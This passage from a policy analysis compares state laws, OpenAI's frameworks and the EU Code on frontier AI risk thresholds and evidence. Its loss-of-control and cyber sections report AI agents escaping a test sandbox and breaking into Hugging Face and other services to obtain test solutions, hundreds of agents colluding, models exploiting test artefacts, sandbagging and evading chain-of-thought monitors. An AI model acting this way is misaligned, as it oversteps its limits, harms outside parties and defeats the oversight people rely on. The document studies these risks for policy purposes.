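A single event that kills 60 people meets SB 53's casualty threshold but falls far below OpenAI's. A thousand events that kill three people each cause 3,000 deaths. That total is large enough for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, but each event is far below SB 53's threshold.

SB 53 doesn't define an incident, so it's uncertain how a court would count the thousand events. If one model attacked a thousand hospitals for ransom as part of a single plan, and three patients died in each, the court could reasonably treat the campaign as one incident. If a thousand unrelated criminals each used their own copy of the model and caused the same total number of deaths, it would be much harder for the court to treat the attacks as one incident.

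Without the single-incident rule, the casualty bar would partly measure popularity, and almost any widely used model would eventually exceed it. If a chatbot has 500 million users and its mistakes contribute to one death a year for every 10 million of them, they contribute to 50 deaths a year. The chatbot would then pass the bar within about a year. One with the same flaws but a tenth of the users would take about ten years.

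However, regulators in other fields add up small harms. A car maker may have to recall a model because of a defect that kills one driver at a time. The single-incident rule is a reasonable way to separate disasters from ordinary product safety, provided that somebody handles the latter.

SB 53's reporting rules partly correct the problem. Developers must report every "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the threshold for these is much lower. A single death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a frontier model, theft of its weights or unauthorised changes to them. If the thousand events were of this kind, the developer would have to report each one within 15 days of discovering it (72 hours in New York), and officials could notice the pattern long before the death toll reached 3,000. But wrong medical advice from a chatbot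 that is working as usual involves none of these, so no number of separate deaths from it would trigger a report.

The lower bar for reporting still leaves out some alarming events. One is the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If the breach injured nobody, it would qualify under California's definition only if the damage was catastrophic or the model used deception to get around OpenAI's controls. The deception would also need to have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. An earlier draft was broader, and according to the committee analysis, the concessions to opponents included limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. That weakens the reports as a warning system,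 since the most useful warnings come before anyone is hurt.

### Sudden or irreversible harm

The state laws have no equivalent of OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". A severe harm meets this requirement if people would feel it immediately, or if it would become inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Speed likely matters because slower harms leave time to respond. If a chatbot begins to recommend dangerous doses of a medicine, doctors can report the first cases, and the company can correct the model before most potential victims ask it for advice. An attack that disables a hundred hospitals in one night leaves no time for correction, so precautions have to be in place beforehand. This is a good argument for duties that apply before a model is released.

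The "or" in the condition matters because a test of suddenness alone could exclude both epidemics and AI self-improvement. An epidemic takes weeks or months to kill most of its victims, but nobody can recall the pathogen. AI self-improvement, another area that OpenAI tracks closely, need not hurt anyone at first. The company includes it because a rapid acceleration that is hard to follow could cause severe harm and might be impossible to remedy.

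Whether the thousand events meet the condition depends on how the model reaches its users. The 3,000 deaths do not happen all at once, so if they come from a service that the developer runs, the developer can shut it down after the first few deaths, and most of the harm is remediable. If they come from copies of a published model, nobody can withdraw those copies, and the harm may be irremediable unless the hospitals can repair their software. The condition makes sense only if it applies to the severe outcome as a whole, because every death is irreversible and any fatal risk would otherwise meet it.

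Even when a harm is slow enough to allow a response, someone has to notice it, trace it to its cause and have the power to act before it becomes permanent. Countries kept selling leaded petrol for decades after doctors first warned about it. Governments could have stopped the harm at any time, but lead had damaged the health of a great many people before they did.

### Harms that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a more general objection in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns what she calls decisive risk, in which one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable system, causes the catastrophe. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure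 computer systems, surveillance and economic instability, interact over time and weaken a society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that the society could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

Her argument depends on this interaction, which can also occur on a much smaller scale. Suppose a winter blackout would kill 40 people in a city where everything else works. Three slow changes then make the city more fragile: hospitals come to depend on software that fails without power, people learn from fake warnings to ignore real ones, and the electricity company loses the engineers who knew how to restart the network by hand. If each change on its own would double the death toll to 80, someone who studied them separately would find 40 extra deaths for each and predict 160 in total. But the effects multiply, so the toll with all three changes is 40 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 320.

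The single-incident rule would miss most of this. No single change kills more than 50 extra people on its own. The blackout kills 320, but a storm may have caused it, in which case no incident involved a frontier model. The condition that harm be instantaneous or irremediable has a similar weakness, because each change looks slow and reversible until the storm.

The California committee's analysis warns that if hospitals and banks all rely on a few frontier models, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. The failure may be sudden, even though this dependence grows gradually through thousands of separate purchases. The analysis discusses this risk alongside job loss and concentrated power, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes nothing like it.

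Supporters of a narrow scope can reply that accumulative harms need other policy tools. In the example, no pre-release test of a model would have revealed that the electricity company would lose its engineers. Several models, some far behind the frontier, probably contributed to the changes, as did decisions by hospitals, employers and officials. The most useful remedies would be backup power, trusted warning systems and staff who can restart the network. A developer can't provide these, but a government could, even if it knew nothing about the models.

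This reply is convincing for the blackout, but it doesn't show that every slow harm belongs outside frontier rules, because those rules can include more than tests before release. OpenAI, for example, believes that monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation better than testing beforehand. The *Frontier Governance Framework* still includes manipulation among the risks that the company must manage, and the company is responsible for the monitoring.

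Kasirzadeh shows that a catastrophe need not be sudden or come from a single event, so a low number of qualifying incidents would be poor evidence that AI is not making a society more fragile. Kasirzadeh does not show how likely an accumulative collapse is, or that stricter duties on frontier developers would prevent one. In practice, it would be very hard to predict which small disruptions would combine. The reply about other instruments gives a good reason to keep most accumulative harms out of tests before release, but no reason to call them less severe. It also depends on someone using those instruments.

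Irreversibility therefore seems a better guide to severity than suddenness, the other part of OpenAI's condition. Suddenness mainly indicates when someone has to act. For gradual harms, the most obvious improvement to the state laws would be for developers to report clusters of similar deaths or injuries even when no single incident meets the threshold, much as drug companies report side effects. This would take little effort and would not require developers to predict how separate harms might combine. It would also give officials a chance to use the time that slow harms are supposed to allow.

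## How much evidence a risk needs, and which risks have it

Describing a disaster that a frontier model might cause is much easier than showing that a real model could cause it, so a list of frontier risks needs a standard of evidence as well as a standard of severity. Two of the five criteria in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set a standard of evidence by requiring that a risk be plausible and measurable. A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm. It is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.

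The plausibility criterion is easy to meet. It requires a path from the model to the harm, regardless of how likely anyone is to complete it. For a pathogen, the path runs from a model's advice to a novice's laboratory work, and from there to an outbreak. The measurability criterion is harder to meet, and it depends on the state of testing as much as on the danger. If nobody knows how to test for an ability, the risk doesn't meet this criterion, however bad the harm would be.

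### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI calls an area of ability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates passes all five tests. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development too.

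A Research Category is an area that could contribute to severe harm but doesn't pass all five tests. OpenAI listed five of these in 2025:

- nuclear and radiological weapons
- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without a person directing them
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown
- sandbagging, which means doing worse on a safety test than in real use
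- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that monitor the model

For these areas, the company mainly promises research, including better tests and public summaries where feasible. It also names possible responses, such as stronger safeguards, but sets no thresholds that would delay a release.

An area can also be on this list for reasons other than missing evidence. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, harms nobody directly, but it would make the tests in every Tracked Category unreliable. OpenAI proposes either finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or assuming the highest score the model might have achieved.

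Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological weapons along with biological and chemical ones. It gave two reasons for the change. The first is that a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. This makes the risk less plausible, because good advice adds little if the person can't get the material. The second is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This makes the risk harder to measure, because a tester who doesn't know how to build a weapon can't tell whether a model's instructions would work.

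OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. It plans to prioritize research on nuclear risks, which it considers likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. The physical barriers are a reasonable basis for paying closer attention to pathogens. Secrecy is a weaker basis, because it limits what OpenAI can find out but doesn't affect what a model can do. Government laboratories could run the tests that the company can't, and OpenAI says it will consult American national security officials.

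### When the evidence is incomplete

When evidence is incomplete, the European Code of Practice invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific knowledge is not a sufficient reason to ignore a serious danger. Companies that sign the Code should consider where the technology is heading as well as what they can already measure. Nuclear and radiological weapons therefore remain among the risks that every signatory must assess.

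Precaution is hard to apply without a test for the danger, because a company can't tell which of its models is the first dangerous one. It has to protect all of them or choose more or less arbitrarily when to start. The list of frontier risks could also grow very long if a risk needed only a conceivable path to disaster to be included.

OpenAI takes a precautionary approach once a category is on its list. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities, and the company tightened its controls before it had finished testing. Uncertainty can therefore keep an area of ability out of the Tracked Categories,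 but it leads to stronger safeguards once the area is included.

This is defensible if the Research Categories receive enough work to move out of that status. A risk that is severe and plausible but hard to measure is better suited to light duties, such as research and disclosure, than to an automatic delay that depends on a test score. However, a company has little commercial reason to develop the missing test, so the risk may remain in a Research Category.

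The revision that OpenAI announced on 18 August could change these rules, but there is no sign yet that it has. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. It describes new monitoring, alignment and security measures during training, but does not mention the five tests or the two kinds of category. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each stage from training to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the April 2025 version, so the five tests formally remain in place.

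The delay matters because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had also promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Astra reached the threshold while OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI paused part of the work and has described many of the new safeguards, which it considers sufficient, but the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check that judgment. In July, OpenAI had also dissolved the team responsible for the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

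### Biological and chemical weapons

At the High threshold, OpenAI worries about a novice with basic technical training who tries to make a known pathogen or chemical weapon. Written instructions leave out much of what experienced scientists know, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, treats the lack of this practical knowledge as one of the main obstacles. The company thinks an attacker would probably need repeated advice tailored to each problem, so it worries less about a single harmful answer than about a long series of them.

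OpenAI gave Astra four written tests of this knowledge, each with a threshold based on how human experts performed. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, the company also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Subject of the test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
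| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds three of the four thresholds, but it exceeds the one for practical knowledge only after the adjustment, which counts refusals as correct answers. Astra answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so its adjusted score is 54. It would have had to answer at least 10 of the refused questions correctly to reach the threshold of 48, and nobody knows whether it would have.

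As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, though it said further laboratory studies might change this. It is also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because they may no longer distinguish between leading models.

The evidence that this risk is specific to the newest models is mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before release. On one virology test, Astra scored 57.8%, the highest SecureBio had seen. But on a test about human pathogens, Astra scored 65.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 66.5%. Astra trailed Sol by six points on another test. These results suggest that Astra has little more knowledge of this kind than Sol. Both models were at or near the frontier when OpenAI released them, so the results don't show whether much weaker models would do as well. To find out whether the risk is specific to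 the newest models, researchers would need to compare novices who use them with novices who use models several years older.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen, or can complete the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. OpenAI says such a pathogen could kill millions of people. The four current tests use harmless substitute tasks, such as predicting how a change to a human protein affects its function. Astra fell short on all four tests. It scored 0.40 on the protein test, against a threshold of 0.60, and 0.45 on a test of how bat coronaviruses enter cells, against a threshold of 0.75.

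These thresholds are much less secure than those based on expert performance. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A test that OpenAI has since retired shows how such measurements can go wrong. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name.

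The steps to causing harm are well described, and models can clearly provide a great deal of information about the obstacles to carrying them out. The largest gap in the evidence is how much that information helps a novice do the laboratory work. The laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no clear benefit to novices, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer models.

### Cyberattacks

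A model can carry out a cyberattack as well as explain it, so the path to harm is shorter. An attacker who found unknown flaws in many systems could reach a power company or a hospital before anyone had a fix ready. To count as Critical, a model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

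The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's specialists, who gave Astra a goal, the source code of widely used software and standard research tools. They supervised the work but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The specialists then discovered that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

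Irregular, an outside security company, found a similar jump from one model to the next. It gave both models 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 while Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, since the targets and conditions differed, but they make the Critical rating a matter of judgment. The definition requires "many" critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two targets. OpenAI combined these cases with other test results and concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

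The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured whether models can complete an entire simulated attack of 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had averaged 16 steps.

A long attack can go from almost impossible to fairly likely to succeed after a modest improvement in the model. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a failure at any step ends the attack. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack with probability 0.9<sup>32</sup>, or about 3%. At 96% per step the probability is 27%, and at 99% it is 72%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model may get several tries at each one, but the calculation shows why a weaker model can complete many of the steps and still be far less likely to finish the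 attack. On the graded reading of specificity, the evidence here is better than any available for biological weapons.

Some test scores overstate the difference. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of them in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it remembered. The company therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

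Evidence about severe consequences is missing. Simulations can leave out the defenders, backups and emergency procedures that could keep a computer failure from killing a patient. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and the test scores don't show which side benefits more.

Cybersecurity is also the category in which the model itself may be the attacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it is the only Tracked Category whose thresholds call for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI's reason is that a model that could act for long periods and break out of its test environment could also defeat the monitoring the company relies on for every other risk.

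### Loss of control

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents had to exploit flaws in an isolated environment, but they escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they gained access to solutions to the test stored there. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

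METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on how long people must be unable to intervene. OpenAI later simulated the incident with an improved monitoring system. According to The Tribune, the new system could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. In the real incident, nobody stopped the agents during those hours. They were outside their authorised limits and beyond effective supervision, so for that time the incident met the definition. But it was a much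 weaker case than the one people usually fear, in which a model keeps resisting after its developer notices and tries to shut it down.

The circumstances also limit what we can infer from the incident. OpenAI had instructed the agents to develop attacks and was running the test without its normal product safeguards, which it believes would have prevented the incident. But nobody told the agents to attack a real company, so this is a real example of a badly specified goal leading to an unauthorised attack.

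Other incidents make it harder to dismiss as one company's mistake. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, The Next Web reports. In September, another OpenAI model found a way to reach the internet from an environment meant to prevent it. This time the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

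Some experts thought the July incident also showed that OpenAI had misjudged its own thresholds. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) identifies the models as Sol and a more capable, unreleased system, and the experts argued that both might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. Finding an unknown flaw and then attacking another company without direction resembles the second condition for a Critical rating. But one successful operation doesn't establish that a model can reliably repeat it against hardened targets. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra, which it says was not involved in the incident.

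Tests since then show that a more capable model can behave more safely than a less capable one. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assignment. Sol, running without the usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

However, a model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model tries to escape in 50% of difficult tasks and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, so it escapes in 0.5% of tasks. A stronger model tries in only 2% of tasks but succeeds in half of its attempts, so it escapes in 1% of tasks. Loss of control is specific to the frontier because only a frontier model has the skill to turn misbehaviour into a severe threat, even though weaker models may misbehave more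 often.

Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence if the model realises that it is being tested. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. The company often monitors a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. It succeeded when instructed to do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage on request. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether it does.

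The model in these tests was told to hide its behaviour, so the results show ability more than inclination. They still weaken the evidence on every other risk, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI has drafted three tiers for loss of control, and the second includes a model that can "reliably evade detection" in a variety of tests. Astra's mixed results seem to fall short of "reliably", but OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. There is now a documented path to harm and some evidence for its early stages, but no accepted measure of how far a model has progressed along it.

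### Automated AI research

If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, the harm would come from what they produced, such as a model that hacks better or escapes supervision more easily, and not from the faster research itself. This suggests that automated research is a source of other risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes AI self-improvement a Tracked Category of its own, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats it as one way loss of control could come about.

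There is good reason to track automated research in its own category, even if it is not a separate kind of harm, because it could undermine the tests and safeguards for everything else. The company will test each new model for dangerous abilities anyway, but testing takes time. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. An eight-week laboratory study would once have finished well before the next generation arrived. At the faster pace, two more generations would arrive by the time it finished.

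The High threshold is lower. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI found that Astra does not meet this threshold. Astra solved 32 (78%) of the 41 problems in a test made from real errors in the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. That was a meaningful improvement on Sol but below the level OpenAI had set as an indication of High ability.

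Astra also did better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI notes that this doesn't show Astra could design and run the training of a frontier model, where a mistake costs far more and takes longer to discover. Such tests cover only parts of a researcher's job. To know how much faster research as a whole has become, a company would have to compare its progress with a credible estimate of what its staff would have achieved without the model. OpenAI attempts something like this with its fivefold measure, but calls it a lagging indicator because the acceleration would already have happened by the time anyone measured it.

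### The official lists compared

The Code names four risks for every signatory: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's list for legal compliance matches these four, but the list in its older framework differs.

| Area | European Code of Practice | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) |
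|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named risk | Tracked Category | Included, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named risk | Research Category | Included, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Cyberattacks | Named risk | Tracked Category | Included, with three tiers |
| Loss of control | Named risk | Several Research Categories cover parts of it | Included, with mostly exploratory tiers |
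| Automated AI research | A possible source of loss of control | Tracked Category | A possible source of loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Named risk | Outside the framework | Included, with an exploratory approach |

The lists mostly agree on weapons and cyberattacks, except for nuclear weapons. They differ most on the risks with the weakest measurements. A regulator can make companies work on loss of control by requiring them to assess it, but it can't give them a reliable test. A company may meet the European requirement with tiers it expects to rewrite, but even that is more than the 2025 framework required.

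Companies can also handle uncertain evidence by adding a lower capability level that calls for attention before the danger becomes severe. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its "critical capability levels" for the threats that need the strictest measures. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas. A lower level can give a company time to improve its tests, as long as reaching it leads to a definite action.

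### What has happened so far

The harm thresholds in the state laws are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. No incident reported in 2026 appears to have come close to either. The breach of Hugging Face was serious for the companies involved, but the published accounts describe intrusions and access to data, with no deaths or injuries. The same seems true of the incidents Anthropic disclosed.

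This is less reassuring than it may sound. The agents in July were trying to do well on a test, and what they were looking for was on an AI company's computers. If the test had led them to a hospital's network, the same skills might have endangered patients, although staff might also have noticed and switched to manual procedures. The incident is good evidence of what the agents could do and how slowly people noticed, but much weaker evidence of how many people such an attack could kill.

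## Disputed cases: persuasion, specialised biology models, harm to users, and economic power

Most official lists include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and disputes about these risks are mainly about evidence. Other risks are harder to place because they seem to meet one condition of the scoping criterion but fail another. An AI-written propaganda campaign could change an election result without injuring anyone. A program that designs viruses could help someone kill many people, but it may lack general abilities such as writing.

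### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and the EU kept it

Anderljung and colleagues listed tailored disinformation as a dangerous capability in 2023. They noted that models might already be useful for writing propaganda, but they were more worried about a future model that could adapt its messages to each recipient, combine text with pictures or sound, and distribute the results itself, for example by getting them into traditional media.

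OpenAI tracked persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework* until April 2025, when it removed the category. Its main reason was that the framework covers only frontier risks that meet its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of the five tests persuasion fails.

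OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It cited its own work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where a picture or video came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. It kept its rules against using its products for political manipulation, campaigning or lobbying, and it still investigates influence operations. With the change, a high score on a persuasion test no longer delays a release under the framework.

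The European Code of Practice makes harmful manipulation one of its four named risks. It defines this as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code emphasises long conversations in which people don't know, or can't reasonably detect, that they are being influenced. It includes the risk because such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. A manipulation campaign can qualify as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act because the Act's definition isn't limited to physical harm.

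The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as severe. Researchers can test whether AI adds anything to human persuasion and whether this requires a frontier model, but they can't determine by experiment whether a manipulated election belongs in the same category as an epidemic.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The researchers later added a follow-up survey. In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control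 group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
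| 132 online survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

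When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a correlation, but it fits the result of slowing the AI down.

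In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The September 2026 follow-up makes the political results look less alarming. Among people who answered again, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

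### Which conditions the evidence bears on

These results are most relevant to marginal risk. AI was more persuasive than the skilled, motivated people it was compared with, and one model can hold far more conversations at once than all the champion debaters a campaign could hire. This makes it harder to argue that AI persuasion adds nothing new. But a regulator that compares each new model with existing ones would learn little from the main results, because they compare AI with people.

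The evidence on specificity points the other way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, found that larger models were generally more persuasive, but that special training could make up for size. Training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for persuasion raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes the wider project, in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Hackenburg as concluding that very small, widely available models can match "massive, proprietary AI systems".

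GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer frontier models may again be more persuasive than small ones. Comparing the 9 points with the 12.9 points would not settle this, because they come from different experiments. Still, if AI persuades mainly by producing many claims quickly, a small model has the same advantage over a human as a large one. Knowing less may not make it much less persuasive, since inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

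The closest evidence on severity concerns voting. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants, and one in 25 Americans, changed how they said they would vote after talking to a chatbot. David Rand, a senior author on the studies, cautioned that intending to vote a certain way is not the same as doing so. After a month, about half of the persuasive effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

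Persuasion that fades can still matter, because an election result stands for years even if voters change their minds a month later. The harder problem for a campaign is getting people to listen. Suppose a candidate in a country with 10 million voters trails by 200,000 votes and needs just over 100,000 of the leader's voters to switch. If one in 25 people who talk to the candidate's chatbot switches, the campaign needs about 2.5 million conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an American campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its chatbot. At that rate, texting the whole electorate would produce 170,000 conversations and 6,800 switched votes.

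Tadepalli argues that success in experiments has not carried over to real politics. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about conversational persuasion, since an advertisement isn't a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli makes a stronger point about attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar one. Their participants were paid, and a campaign can't count on strangers giving it 14 minutes of their time.

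The 2023 description of the danger included spreading disinformation as well as producing it, whereas the experiments tested only the conversation. But a company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. If it, or someone with secret access to its systems, gave the chatbot a political aim, the response rate would no longer be much of an obstacle.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them. A rule would need this distinction because some persuasion is probably useful, such as a doctor's chatbot talking a patient out of a false belief about vaccines. The distinction is hard to apply, though. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection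 with people's sense that their partner had lied to them.

### How OpenAI handles manipulation in Europe

The European rules require OpenAI to address manipulation anyway. The definition of manipulation in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Unlike the Code, it does not specifically mention attempts to influence a few people who make high-stakes decisions.

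OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and sets capability tiers for them. It says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation, and its manipulation section contains no tiers.

This is hard to reconcile with the Code's Measure 4.1, which requires companies to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company may use other criteria only if tiers don't suit a risk and the risk is not one of the four named ones. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gives to the EU's AI Office may contain more.

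OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release is defensible. A laboratory test can measure how far a model shifts opinions, but not whether anyone will run a campaign or whether people will read it. Tests for biological weapons have the same limitation, since they can't measure how many people want to make one. But a few successful attackers could cause a biological disaster, while a campaign to influence millions of people usually has to be large enough for somebody to notice.

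That argument doesn't cover persuasion aimed at a few people. A model might be able to avoid correction by convincing only the employee who reviews its behaviour, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues mention. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists a related ability, "successful social engineering attacks when needed", under long-range autonomy, one of its Research Categories. The strongest public safety reason for including persuasion in frontier rules is its possible part in loss of control. The case for including mass political persuasion depends first on whether lawmakers count damage to democracy as a threat to public safety. Even if they do, the evidence so far leaves real doubt that the risk is specific to frontier models.

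### Specialised biology models

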